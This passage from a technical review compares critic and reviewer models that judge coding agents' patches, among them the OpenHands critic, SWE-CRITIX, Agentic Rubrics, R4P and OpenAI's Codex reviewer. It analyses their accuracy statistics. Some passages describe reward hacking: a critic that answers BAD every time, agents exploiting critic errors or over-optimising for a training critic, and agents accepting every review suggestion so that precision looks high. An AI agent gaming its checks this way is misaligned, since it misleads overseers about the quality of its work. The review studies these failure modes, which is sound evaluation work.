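The table also shows that how well a critic selects on SWE-bench is largely separate from how well it predicts real outcomes. The critic that counted "at least half kept" as success was close to chance on real segments, at 0.54, but its best-of-8 result was within two points of the best critic's. SWE-RM's developers found that selection was a poor guide to a critic's value in training, and here it is also a poor guide to a critic's value on users' own work.

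### What an AUC of 0.69 allows

On real segments, the best critic identified good work with a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.87. A rule that accepts everything would have a precision of about 0.54, the share of successes.

| Of 1,083 real segments | Critic accepts | Critic rejects |
|---|---|---|
| About 585 successes | 509 | 76 |
| About 498 failures | 339 | 159 |

The critic accepts about two-thirds of the failures, whereas the sole judge in the earlier base-rate example could accept at most about 2% of faulty patches. Some of the segments counted as failures may contain good code that the user dropped because the plan changed, which no critic could predict from the trajectory. Even so, a team cannot rely on the critic's verdict to merge code, because the verdict is right 60% of the time and approving everything would be right 54% of the time.

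A stricter threshold would improve precision but reject many more successes. If the scores of successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, a critic with an AUC of 0.69 that lets through only 5% of the failures would also reject more than four-fifths of the successes, so people would still have to review nearly everything.

The critic's rejections are more useful than its approvals. About two-thirds of the segments it rejects are failures, compared with 46% of all segments. It can therefore help reviewers find work to recheck, as long as they don't assume that the segments it doesn't reject are correct.

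### The gains on SWE-bench

The paper's abstract reports three benefits: better selection, cheaper selection and better training data. All are smaller than they first appear.

On the 148 tasks where some attempts passed and others failed, using the critic to choose one of eight attempts raised the success rate from 57.9% to 73.8%, a gain of 15.9 points. On the other 352 tasks, all eight attempts passed or all eight failed, so no critic could change the result. Over the full 500 tasks, the gain is 15.9 × 148/500, or about 4.7 points. That is roughly 24 more tasks solved, compared with 62 more for a perfect selector.

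Even this gain may come from recognising which model wrote an attempt rather than from judging how good the attempt is. The critic gained 3.9 points over random choice when all four attempts came from Sonnet, 2.6 when all four came from Opus, and 14.8 when the four were drawn from both models. The comparison is rough because the sets of tasks may differ. Still, a critic that had only learned to recognise the stronger model's style would gain from a mixture even if it could not tell that model's good attempts from its bad ones. Counting how often the critic chose each model's attempts would help to test this explanation.

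In the same experiment, a critic trained on survival labels alone gained 7.0 points with Sonnet's attempts but lost 8.1 with Opus's, presumably because it relied on a pattern that went with success in one model's work but not in the other's. Learning the features as well gave the smaller but positive gains on both, although the version that counted half-kept code as success still lost 1.2 points with Opus. A company that changes the model behind its agent should therefore test its critic again, because the critic may make the new model's results worse.

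Early stopping aims to save attempts by accepting the first one that scores above 0.5. Wang and colleagues report a gain of 17.7 points over random choice with an average of 1.35 attempts, 83% fewer than eight. Random choice needs only one attempt, so early stopping uses 35% more attempts than no selection.

The 17.7-point gain is also doubtful. By the same measure, every critic gained at least 12.8 points, and the one trained only on benchmark tests gained 12.9 although it ranked attempts worse than chance. There are also too few retries to explain the best critic's result on the mixed tasks. With 0.35 retries per task, about half would have to turn a failure into a success, even if none replaced an attempt that was already right.

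The early-stopping scores may cover all 500 tasks, while the baseline of 57.9% covers only the 148 mixed ones, which would explain the numbers. Another comparison in the paper puts random choice at 73.2%, which matches the full set. The best critic would then have scored 57.9 + 17.7 = 75.6%, only 2.4 points above random choice. The benchmark-trained critic would have scored 70.8%, which is worse than random, as its ranking would suggest. Wang and colleagues do not describe the calculation this way, so this explanation is a guess, but there is reason to doubt the published gain.

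The last benefit concerns training data. The researchers trained a Qwen coding model separately on three equally sized sets of real segments and tested each version on SWE-bench Verified.

| Training segments | Tasks solved, of 500 |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 233 |
| Chosen at random | 231 |
| Chosen by the critic | 239 |
| Every line survived | 252 |

The segments the critic chose added six tasks, or 1.2 points, which could easily be luck. Segments whose code had survived added 19. For now, a team that has records of what users kept would do better to train on them directly than to rely on the critic's predictions.

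### The critic in daily use

OpenHands offers the critic in its products, but its documentation still marks it as experimental. According to OpenHands' *Critic (Experimental)*, the user sees a predicted chance of success while the agent works. An optional setting sends the agent back to improve its work if that chance is below 60%, or if the critic rates the probability of a particular fault above 75%. The agent then gets a message with the score and the suspected faults, such as "Insufficient Testing (82%)", and tries again, up to three times by default.

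The paper tested a different use, in which the critic chose among separate attempts on SWE-bench. Here the agent revises the same work, so a false alarm can lead it to break code that was already correct. The critic's calibration also matters because the threshold is fixed. OpenHands leaves the setting off by default.

Wang and Smith (2026), in *The Verification Stack*, present the critic as the first of several checks, screening the agent's work before the agent shares any code. A review agent then reads the pull request and flags high-risk changes for a person. Another agent runs the software as a user would, opening pages or sending requests, and reports what happened. Because everything the critic accepts goes on to stronger checks, a weak critic does limited damage.

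Wang and Smith say the critic is highly accurate on production data. The paper's figures imply that it was right about 62% of the time, so either the critic has improved a lot since March 2026 or they overstate its accuracy.

OpenHands also judges its review agent by what people kept. A language model checks which suggestions on each pull request made it into the merged code. The review agent's precision is the share of its suggestions that did, and by this measure it is approaching the human reviewers. However, a review with no suggestions counts as perfectly precise, which favours a reviewer that often makes none. OpenHands also provides a tool that lets the coding agent read the review comments, make the changes and repeat until every check passes. If an agent accepts whatever the reviewer proposes, the reviewer's precision will approach 100% whether or not its suggestions are good.

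Code survival has the same weakness. It is informative because somebody looked at the code and decided what to keep. As developers leave more of that decision to agents, more code will survive, and its survival will be less informative.

Wang and colleagues recommend that people check the critic's results, and that critics serve as "one signal among many, not as the sole arbiter of quality". They warn that relying on the critic alone could lead to reward hacking or missed faults outside the 24 features, and that the critic may not transfer to other users or products.

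### SWE-CRITIX: more labels, but from tests

The critic that Hu and Chong released in October 2026 avoids the shortage of survival labels by learning from test results instead, which are plentiful. It was trained on about 119,000 trajectories, 28 times the number of survival labels that OpenHands had for training, and it has 30 billion parameters, compared with 4 billion for the OpenHands critic.

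The critic also writes an analysis before it gives a verdict. To train it to do this, Hu and Chong showed GPT-5.5 a successful and a failed attempt at the same issue and had it explain what made the difference. They rewrote these explanations so that each covered a single trajectory, and trained the critic on about 10,000 of them. They then used reinforcement learning on the remaining trajectories, with a reward of +1 for a verdict that matched the tests and −1 for one that did not. Accuracy rose from 57% to 66% after training on the explanations, and to 78% after reinforcement learning.

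The overall figure conceals large differences between the three task collections that supplied the trajectories.

| Collection | Critic's accuracy | Accuracy of accepting everything | Failures the critic accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 62% | 68% | 48% |
| SWE-rebench | 78% | 65% | 23% |
| SWE-smith | 82% | 66% | 39% |

On R2E-Gym, the critic is right less often than a rule that approves every attempt. Hu and Chong suggest that R2E-Gym may have supplied too little training data, but a private company's codebase would have supplied none.

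SWE-CRITIX accepts 36% of failures overall, compared with about 68% for the OpenHands critic. A test result is probably easier to predict than a user's decision, so the lower rate does not make SWE-CRITIX the better judge of everyday work. All the trajectories used to train and test SWE-CRITIX came from one Qwen model working inside the OpenHands agent. OpenHands' experience with Sonnet and Opus suggests that its accuracy could drop on another model's work. Hu and Chong plan to add trajectories from other agents. They have not yet compared SWE-CRITIX with other critics or used it for selection or training.

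They also have not yet studied whether its written analyses are sound. If the analyses are sound, a reviewer could check the stated reason against the code, which isn't possible with only a score.

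## Agentic Rubrics and R4P: judging a patch without running it

SWE-CRITIX gives its reasons after reading an agent's work. A critic can also write down what a good patch must do before any patch exists, so that people can correct those requirements first. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, presents a method of this kind. R4P, a critic from ByteDance and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, compares several patches with one another.

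Agentic Rubrics and R4P judge patches without running them, so both can be used where there are no tests. *Scalable Supervising Software Agents with Patch Reasoner* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which introduced R4P, collected small pull requests from popular Python projects and found that only 28% came with tests.

### From an issue to a checklist

Agentic Rubrics starts with a coding agent that does not try to fix the issue. The agent, usually Claude Sonnet 4.5, gets the issue and the codebase as it stood before the fix. It has up to 30 turns to search files, read code and run commands. It can read the existing tests, but not the hidden tests, the original fix or the project's history. It then writes a checklist, or rubric, with four kinds of item:

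- File change: the patch edits the right places and nothing else.
- Spec alignment: the patch does what the issue asks.
- Integrity: the patch doesn't weaken tests, rename things everywhere or add needless dependencies.
- Runtime: the changed code should behave correctly when it runs.

Each item has a weight from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (must have). Sonnet 4.5 writes more than 20 items per issue on average.

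A second model, GPT-5, then reads the issue, the checklist and one patch, and marks each item as met (1) or not met (0). If item *i* has weight *w*ᵢ and mark *s*ᵢ, the patch's score is

*S* = Σ*w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ*w*ᵢ.

One of the paper's examples comes from Matplotlib, a plotting library. Saving a figure with a small inset plot could crash the program when a setting that trims the margins was on. An agent's patch stopped the crash by reporting the inset's size as zero, and it passed all the tests. But the trimming then ignored the inset, so the saved figure could come out wrong. The items below are shortened from the checklist for this issue, but the weights and marks are only illustrative.

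| Kind | Item | Weight | Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| File change | Sets the inset's figure before measuring its size | 3 | no |
| File change | Leaves unrelated methods and classes alone | 2 | yes |
| Spec alignment | Stops the error in the bug report | 3 | yes |
| Integrity | Does not weaken or skip existing tests | 2 | yes |
| Runtime | Keeps the inset's position and size correct | 3 | no |

The patch meets items worth 7 of the 13 points, so it scores 0.54. The runtime item identifies a real fault that the tests missed. The first item is more doubtful because it requires one particular repair, and others could also stop the crash. The full checklist repeats this requirement in nearly the same words, so a good patch that fixes the crash another way would lose points twice.

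### Choosing among 16 attempts

Raghavendra and colleagues had two Qwen models attempt each SWE-bench Verified task 16 times, then compared ways to choose one attempt.

| Share of tasks solved | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Patch most similar to the other attempts | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a fix written by an agent | 35.0% | 49.6% |
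| GPT-5 asked directly whether the patch is correct | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Agentic Rubrics | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The checklists beat the best alternative by 3.5 and 4.0 points, or about 18 and 20 tasks. They cost about 29 cents per task for all 16 attempts, compared with 52 cents for agent-written tests. Combining the checklists with the agent-written tests worked better than using either alone. The comparison doesn't include trained critics such as SWE-RM. It also leaves out the benchmark's hidden tests, as SWE-RM's own comparison does.

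When Sonnet 4.5 wrote the checklists from the issue alone, without access to the repository, the results fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B, to 36.6%, and by 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder. The Qwen3-32B result was slightly worse than asking GPT-5 directly about each patch, so at least for that agent's patches, a checklist helped only if its items reflected the code.

Access to the repository makes the checklist items more specific. For one issue, the checklist written without access required a patch that targets the parser's handling of relational operators, while the one written with access required a new method called `visit_Compare` in a named class. A judge can easily check for that method, but the item also penalises any correct fix that doesn't add it.

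On Qwen3-32B's patches, the checklist scores had an AUC of 0.886 against the test results, though this figure seems to pool patches from all tasks. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues at the software company Faros AI, 2026) measured the AUC within each task, using newer models and an adapted prompt. The average was 0.826 across 400 tasks that some of 15 systems had passed and others had failed. On 35 of those tasks, the ranking was no better than chance.

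The scores also separated good patches from bad ones less clearly when the agent was stronger. Passing patches scored 0.48 higher on average than failing ones for the weakest of the 15 systems, but only 0.06 higher for the strongest, which used Claude Opus 4.5. Overly strict tests may explain some of this, since a strong agent's "failures" probably include more patches that are actually correct. A strong agent's mistakes may also be harder to see in the code. Either way, the good results with Qwen3-32B may not carry over to current agents.

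### When the tests accept a patch and the checklist does not

Raghavendra and colleagues also examined patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7, their threshold for acceptance. On a subset of 100 tasks, they had a model classify the checklist items that these patches failed. It rated 54% of the failed items as substantive objections. The main objections were that the patch left the root cause in place (17.5% of all failed items) or missed an edge case (15.1%).

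The model was GPT-5, which had also originally marked the items as failed, though it now used more reasoning. The paper reports no human check of these ratings. GPT-5 may be biased toward its earlier verdicts, which would make the 54% too high. The figure could also be too low, because GPT-5 judged against the original fix and the tests and may have rejected valid objections that went beyond them.

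The other 46% of the failed items were of little use. Some required one particular implementation when several would work. Others repeated another item, contradicted the issue or the original fix, assumed a different test setup, or failed because of a scoring error.

These percentages count checklist items, so they don't show how often it was right to reject a patch. *Agentic Rubrics* (2026), a company post, describes the failures as substantive in 54% of the disagreements, which is easy to misread as a share of patches. A patch that scores below 0.7 has usually failed several items. If it failed three, and each had an independent 54% chance of being a sound objection, the chance that at least one was sound would be 90%. But items can fail together for the same bad reason, as the two about the inset's figure could, so the share of justified rejections may be much lower than 90%.

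A team that ignored low scores on passing patches would miss many real faults, and maintainers reject about half of such patches. But if low checklist scores blocked patches, the agent would often have to change good code to meet a pointless requirement. The original human fixes in SWE-bench Verified give a rough idea of how often this might happen. When Gerek and colleagues scored them, 9% fell below 0.5 and a quarter fell below about 0.74. Blocking every patch below 0.7 would therefore have stopped between 9% and 25% of the fixes that the projects had merged.

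A fixed threshold is also unreliable because the score depends on which checklist the agent writes. Rescoring a patch with the same checklist barely changed its score, but writing a new checklist for the same issue changed the score by about 0.11 on average, enough to push many patches across the threshold.

The checklist is sometimes right when the tests are wrong. For the Django date field whose tests require the unexplained text "0-0-0", nine of 15 patches made a simple repair and scored 1.0 on the checklist, but all 15 failed the tests. In another Django task, a patch passed the tests but scored 0.083. One item it failed reflected a real regression in how the database groups results, but most of the lost points came from other items, including some that required the original fix's method or that the judge marked wrongly.

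The judge can also make mistakes unrelated to the checklist. Four patches made the same single effective change to a Django setting, but three scored 0.76 and one scored 0.24. A patch for the astronomy library astropy scored 0.943 even though a syntax error stopped the code from loading. A syntax checker could have caught it without running the project, so it makes sense to use one before any critic of this kind.

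### R4P: comparing patches with one another

R4P takes an issue and four patches together as input. It generates written reasoning about the patches, then lists those it judges correct, which may be all of them or none. The input does not include the repository, the agents' trajectories or any test results.

Models tend to be too generous when they judge one patch alone. Comparing patches can reveal small but important differences, such as whether a patch handles a missing value. Patches that edit different places can also give the critic more context about the code. Judging patches in groups raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 55.9% to 61.9% without further training, and training the model to become R4P raised accuracy to 72.2%.

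This advantage is smaller in ordinary code review, where there is usually only one patch. Xu and colleagues fill incomplete groups with empty patches, so a single patch has nothing useful to be compared with. Comparison is also unlikely to reveal a mistake that all four patches share.

R4P does not need tests when it judges a patch, but it learned from test results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made six attempts at each of 2,438 SWE-Gym tasks, and the tests labelled each attempt as correct or faulty. For a group of *N* patches, R4P's reward in training was

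*r* = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*y*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ*],

where *y*ᵢ is its verdict on patch *i*, *y*ᵢ* is the test result, and the bracketed term is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Suppose patches 1 and 3 are correct, and R4P lists 1 and 4. It is right to accept patch 1 and reject patch 2, but wrong about the other two, so its reward is 0.5. An answer in the wrong format gets 0.

Xu and colleagues expect this objective to make it harder for the critic to hack its reward. A critic that judges one patch has only two possible answers and may settle on one, as Nebius's critic did when it answered BAD every time. With four patches there are 16 possible answers, so a lucky guess is less likely to earn the full reward. But partial credit weakens this argument, because random guessing earns 0.5 on average whether there is one patch or four, as does accepting every patch when half are correct.

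The more convincing advantage is that the critic can earn one of five reward levels instead of two, so training can favour an answer that is only partly better. In the experiments, training was stable on groups of patches but not on single patches. An agent could still learn to exploit R4P's errors, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that R4P stays fixed while the agent changes.

R4P was tested on 1,340 patches, half of them correct. It was 72.2% accurate, about the same as OpenAI's o3 (71.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (72.7%), which judged the same groups of patches. If R4P makes mistakes equally often on correct and faulty patches, it accepts about 28% of the faulty ones. At that rate, in a set where only 30% of the patches are correct, just over half of those it accepts would be correct.

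Xu and colleagues also used R4P as the only reward for training an agent called Mini-SE, which can search and edit code but never runs it. Mini-SE trained on 4,578 issues that were not in R4P's training data. After training, it solved 26.2% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per task, apparently 10 points more than before. When R4P chose among 16 attempts, the figure rose to 32.8%.

This experiment tests a critic as sole judge more cleanly than SWE-RM's does, because R4P had not trained on results from the same tasks. It shows that such a critic can improve a fairly weak agent. The training tasks came from a collection that has tests, so the researchers could also have trained a copy of Mini-SE on test results. They did not, so it is unclear how much the agent lost by learning from R4P instead.

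### What a person can inspect and correct

SWE-RM gives a reviewer only a number. R4P also gives its reasoning, but a reviewer can dispute it only after R4P has judged the patches, and pointing out a mistake does not change how R4P will judge the next group. With a checklist, someone who knows the project can delete a bad item or add a missing one before the judge sees any patches, and the correction applies to every patch for that issue. The features OpenHands used as training labels are also readable, but they describe an agent's general behaviour, not the requirements of a particular task.

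It also helps to read the failed items after scoring, because the score alone can hide a fault. In the Matplotlib example, deleting the demand for one particular repair raises the patch's score from 7/13 to 7/10, which reaches the 0.7 threshold even though the patch still gets the inset wrong. The score is an average, so a patch can make up for failing a must-have item by meeting easy ones, such as leaving the tests alone.

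*Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a study at Google in which a model drafted a checklist for each of 50 bugs after seeing the original fix. Developers then reviewed the drafts and found something to change in 44 of them. Agentic Rubrics does not show the original fix to the model that writes the checklist, so its drafts may need more correction.

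People also judge patches more consistently when they share a checklist. In an earlier part of the Google study, three raters each wrote their own requirements and then judged 52 patches. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Three new raters who shared carefully prepared checklists reached 0.66 on the same patches. Much of the original disagreement was therefore about what a valid fix should do.

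Gemini 2.5 Pro then used the corrected checklists to judge 115 patches that had already passed the test for their bug. On the 70% of patches where three human raters had independently agreed, its precision in identifying valid patches was 0.80 and its recall was 0.94. Across all 115, precision fell to 0.65, so the raters had rejected about a third of the patches it approved. Gerek and colleagues report that the judge agreed less with people when it used the uncorrected drafts.

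Errors in a checklist could do more damage if an agent were trained on its scores. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines this setting. Raghavendra and colleagues used their checklists only for selection and left training, with its risk of reward hacking, to future work. *SWE-TRACE* (2026), by contrast, describes a reward based on criteria written for each issue, which also cover how the agent works. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a checklist-based critic to choose training examples, and reports that designing good checklists is still largely manual work.

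Correcting the checklist may not be worthwhile for every patch. The median original fix in SWE-bench Verified changes seven lines, which a reviewer could probably read faster than a checklist of more than 20 items. Correction makes more sense when several agents attempt the same task or when the change is large. Even then, a reviewer is more likely to notice a bad item than a missing one. To find missing items, someone has to list the requirements without starting from the checklist.

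## OpenAI's Codex reviewer: a critic built for daily use

Checking a critic's comments takes time, so OpenAI designed the review agent in Codex, its coding product, to make few enough bad comments that developers would keep reading its reviews. When Trębacz and colleagues described the agent in December 2025, it was reviewing every pull request inside OpenAI. It had also been reviewing more than 100,000 external pull requests a day since at least October.

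### From a pull request to a comment

A review starts when somebody comments "@codex review" on a pull request or, if the project has turned on automatic reviews, when somebody opens one. According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), the reviewer compares the stated purpose of the pull request with the actual changes, follows the code that depends on them, and runs code and tests to see how they behave. It then posts its findings as an ordinary GitHub review. According to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, it reports only problems of the two highest priorities, P0 and P1. The pull request's author can reply "@codex fix the P1 issue" to have the coding agent attempt a repair.

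Most earlier attempts at automated review gave the model only the diff (the changed lines) and perhaps a little surrounding code. That is the fastest way to review, but many mistakes depend on code elsewhere. Suppose a patch makes a search function return nothing, instead of an empty list, when there are no matches. The diff may look harmless, but code in another file that loops over the result will now crash. A reviewer with access to the repository can find that code, and it can reproduce the crash if it can also run the code. Nebius's critic missed a similar mistake because the second file never appeared in the agent's trajectory.

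Running the code also makes a comment easier to check. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude models on plausible but wrong patches. Of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch, 216 included a reproduction, meaning an input with its output or a command with its result. The patch's author can rerun the reproduction instead of working out whether the reviewer's reasoning is sound.

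OpenAI asked experienced software engineers to rate the correctness and importance of review comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. Given only the diff, GPT-5 made many high-impact comments but also many false alarms. With access to the repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI had trained specifically for code review, was even less likely to make incorrect or unimportant comments.

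OpenAI describes the effects of repository access and code execution together, so it is unclear how much each helped. The engineers also did not maintain these projects, which makes their ratings less certain.

CodeRabbit, which sells its own review tool, got a similar result from the trained model. Its *GPT-5 Codex how it solves for GPT-5's drawbacks* reports about 32% fewer comments and about 35% higher precision than with GPT-5. If half of GPT-5's comments were correct, then for every 100 comments GPT-5 made, the trained model would make 68, of which 46 would be correct. That would be 4 fewer correct comments and 28 fewer incorrect ones. On CodeRabbit's set of 25 hard cases, the trained model scored 64% and GPT-5 scored 60%, a difference of about one case.

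### What changed in 2026

By July 2026, the reviewer also worked in the terminal, in the desktop app and in the automated pipelines that build and test a project, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Four Surfaces, One Reviewer* (2026). OpenAI's *Codex for almost everything* announced that the app can also help developers address GitHub review comments.

OpenAI has also changed the model it recommends. The 2025 report covered GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, while OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK*, a guide for teams building their own reviewer, recommends GPT-5.5. Qodo, which also sells a review tool, found that GPT-5.6 caught about the same proportion of real problems as GPT-5.5 but raised fewer false alarms. Qodo tested the models in its own tool, so its result is only indirect evidence about OpenAI's reviewer.

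A more important change concerns knowledge that is not in the code. Projects could already put review guidelines in a file called AGENTS.md. In July 2026, OpenAI added support for more detailed rules, which the reviewer can cite in its comments. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) gives an example from Codex itself. One part of the software sends an internal message named `rawResponseItem/completed`, which is marked as experimental in the code, although Codex Cloud already depends on it. If someone tidying the code renamed it `rawResponseItem/done`, the program would still compile, but Codex Cloud would stop receiving the message. AGENTS.md therefore includes a rule that the reviewer must check for breaking changes to these messages, even experimental ones.

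OpenAI tested such rules on a set of known violations and safe changes. With the rules, the reviewer reported 98% of the violations, compared with 58.3% in the baseline. Srikanth gives no figure for false alarms on the safe changes, however, and warns that broad rules can easily create noise. The test also did not measure how well the reviewer handles unwritten conventions.

These rules serve some of the same purposes as the checklists in Agentic Rubrics, but people write the rules once and the reviewer applies them to every later change in that part of the project. Correcting a bad rule is therefore more worthwhile than correcting a checklist used for only one issue.

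### When a comment is worth posting

Trębacz and colleagues want a comment's expected benefit to outweigh the trouble it causes. They express its value as

*P*(correct) × *C*(saved) − *C*(checking) − *P*(incorrect) × *C*(false alarm),

where *C*(saved) is the cost that a correct comment avoids, *C*(checking) is the cost of a person checking the comment, and *C*(false alarm) is the further damage if the comment is wrong.

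Suppose a comment has a 0.9 chance of being correct and, if correct, would save 60 minutes of later repair. Checking it takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. The comment's expected value is 0.9 × 60 − 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 48 minutes, so the reviewer should post it. A comment that has a 0.2 chance of being correct and would save only 10 minutes has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 − 5 − 0.8 × 10 = −11 minutes, so the reviewer should leave it out.

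Setting the value to zero gives the lowest probability at which a comment is worth posting:

(*C*(checking) + *C*(false alarm)) / (*C*(saved) + *C*(false alarm)).

If checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10, a comment that would save 10 minutes needs a 75% chance of being correct. One that would save 60 minutes needs only 21%, and one that would save ten hours needs 2.5%. A comment that would save less than the 5 minutes needed to check it isn't worth posting, even if it is certain to be correct. OpenAI's example is a comment pointing out a typo in a code comment in someone's personal research notebook.

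The formula therefore justifies leaving out doubtful comments on small matters, but it would allow many doubtful comments about serious bugs. It doesn't account for people abandoning a tool that wastes their time, which is why OpenAI favored precision and accepted a modest loss of recall. For example, a reviewer that finds 80 of 100 bugs helps developers with only about 40 if they read half its comments, while one that finds 60 helps with 54 if they read nine comments in ten.

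How much recall a team should give up depends on how much harm its bugs do. In the CodeRabbit example, checking GPT-5's 100 comments and dealing with its 50 false alarms would take 1,000 minutes. The trained model's 68 comments and 22 false alarms would take 560. GPT-5's reviews would therefore take 440 more minutes and yield 4 more good comments, which would be worthwhile if a good comment saved over 110 minutes on average and people kept reading all the comments. Catching a bug in a payment system could easily save more time than that.

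Teams can change the reviewer's balance between precision and recall with instructions, which can range from "only output the most critical and certain breaking issues" to "share as many findings ...". In OpenAI's tests, such instructions raised one and lowered the other. GPT-5.1-Codex with repository access had higher precision and recall than GPT-5.

### Why the training critic should be a different model

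OpenAI also uses automated checks as a reward when it trains Codex to write code, but argues that these checks should not come from the critic that reviews code for people. Nobody has to read the training critic's output, so OpenAI prefers it to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it raises false alarms. The training critic can also receive extra information about the task, so it does not have to infer what the developer wanted. The deployed reviewer often gets an incomplete description, and it wastes somebody's time when it infers the developer's intention incorrectly.

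This fits the finding in *The Verifier is the Curriculum* that wrong solutions harmed training more than the loss of correct ones did. But over-reporting can still do harm if it affects some attempts more than others. A false complaint that lowers every attempt's score equally has no effect when the training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward, as it did for SWE-RM. If the critic wrongly complains only about attempts that add a helper function, the agent will learn to avoid helper functions.

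Trębacz and colleagues also worry that an agent that over-optimises for its training critic may produce overly cautious or stylised work, such as code full of checks for errors that can't occur. This would frustrate developers and could make later review harder. A reviewer identical to the training critic would be unlikely to flag such work, because the critic rewarded it during training.

OpenAI reports no experiment that compares one shared critic with two separate ones. SWE-RM's experiments support part of the argument, though, because two critics that selected patches equally well gave very different results in training. A team should therefore retest a critic before using it for a new purpose.

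### What authors do with the comments

The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself in the cloud. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests. The rate across OpenAI's engineering work was 52.7%. If all three figures cover the same set of comments, those on fully Codex-written code can make up only a small share of the total, because the overall rate is so close to 53%.

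These are useful signs that people don't simply ignore the reviewer, but a weak measure of its precision. An author may change correct code because it is quicker than arguing, especially if Codex makes the change. OpenAI says Codex often helps authors address the comments. An author may also ignore a correct comment because the problem is minor, they plan to fix it later, or they mistakenly think the comment is wrong.

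Two reviewers with very different precision could have the same share of their comments lead to a change. Suppose 70% of one reviewer's comments are correct, and authors act on 65% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. The share that leads to a change is 0.70 × 0.65 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 51.5%. If only 45% of another reviewer's comments are correct, but authors act on 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones, the share is also 51.5%. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, recommend treating acceptance as a sign of how people respond, not as a measure of precision.

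The difference between 46% and 53% is just as hard to interpret. The reviewer may raise more false alarms on Codex's code, or people may care less about improving code they did not write. More than 80% of the reactions people left on comments were positive, but this only covers people who chose to react.

None of these figures shows how many bugs the reviewer misses, because authors can accept only the comments it makes. A reviewer that reported only the most obvious bugs might have a high acceptance rate. OpenAI says that fewer merged pull requests now need a later bug fix, which would be better evidence, but it gives no numbers. Better coding models could also have caused the improvement.

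Measuring how many bugs a reviewer misses requires a set of known problems. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) turns human reviewers' comments into tests. A review agent comments on the same pull request, a separate coding agent revises the code in response, and the tests show whether the revision fixed the problem the human raised. In Daniel Vaughan's blog post about the results, *The Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), Codex passes 20.1% of the tests and four review agents together pass 41.5%. Vaughan also reports that 84% of the agents' comments were useful, so the agents seem to have found real problems that the human reviewers had not raised. Human reviewers often raise smaller matters that Codex leaves out on purpose, and the coding agent can fail to act on a good comment, so the low score does not mean that Codex misses 80% of serious bugs.

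Datadog, which makes monitoring software, tried Codex on the company's own past failures. According to *AI Code Review at Scale*, a blog post about the trial, Datadog's engineers thought Codex's feedback would have made a difference in more than ten cases, about 22% of the incidents they examined. They already knew what had gone wrong, which can make a vague warning seem more helpful than it would have been at the time. Catching a fifth of the failures that got past the company's other checks would still be very useful, but a reviewer that missed the other four-fifths would not be acceptable as the sole judge.

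### When a model reviews its own code

Codex uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it, so the reviewer may miss the model's own mistakes. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a writer and a reviewer from one model family as "two samples from the same prior". If the model misunderstands a request when writing the code, it may well misunderstand it in the same way when reviewing the code.

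OpenAI still has reason to expect self-review to work. Writing a correct change can require a long search through possible solutions, but showing that a change is wrong may require only one input that makes it fail. The reviewer may therefore find a mistake that the same model made, with much less computation than writing the code required.

To test this, OpenAI collected problems in its own codebase that an earlier review model had reported and people had confirmed. It then varied the number of tokens GPT-5.1-Codex could use to find them again. Even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the serious problems. More tokens mainly improved its calibration and reduced false alarms. But recall was consistently lower on Codex-written code than on human-written code, and it fell faster as the token limit decreased.

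One possible explanation is that the model accepts its own mistakes as correct on a quick reading. Another is that Codex tests its code and repairs the obvious mistakes before review, so the remaining ones are harder to find. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and it can't reveal mistakes that successive review models all miss, because the set contains only problems that an earlier model found. Still, a team that wants to save money on reviews should be more careful about cutting the budget for code that the reviewing model wrote.

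Evidence from outside OpenAI suggests a model can correct many of its own mistakes. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) used 116 medium and hard programming problems. One model drafted a solution, and the same model or another one reviewed it without running it. The table shows the share of final solutions that passed the tests.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Codex | Reviewed by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
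| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 91.4% |

Codex's pass rate rose 12.9 points when it reviewed its own drafts and 18.1 points when Claude reviewed them. But Codex's reviews of Claude's drafts lowered Claude's pass rate by 8.6 points, because some replaced working solutions with faulty ones. The reviewer's skill therefore mattered at least as much as whether the reviewer was a different model from the one that wrote the draft. The problems were self-contained, so the result may not hold for changes to a large repository.

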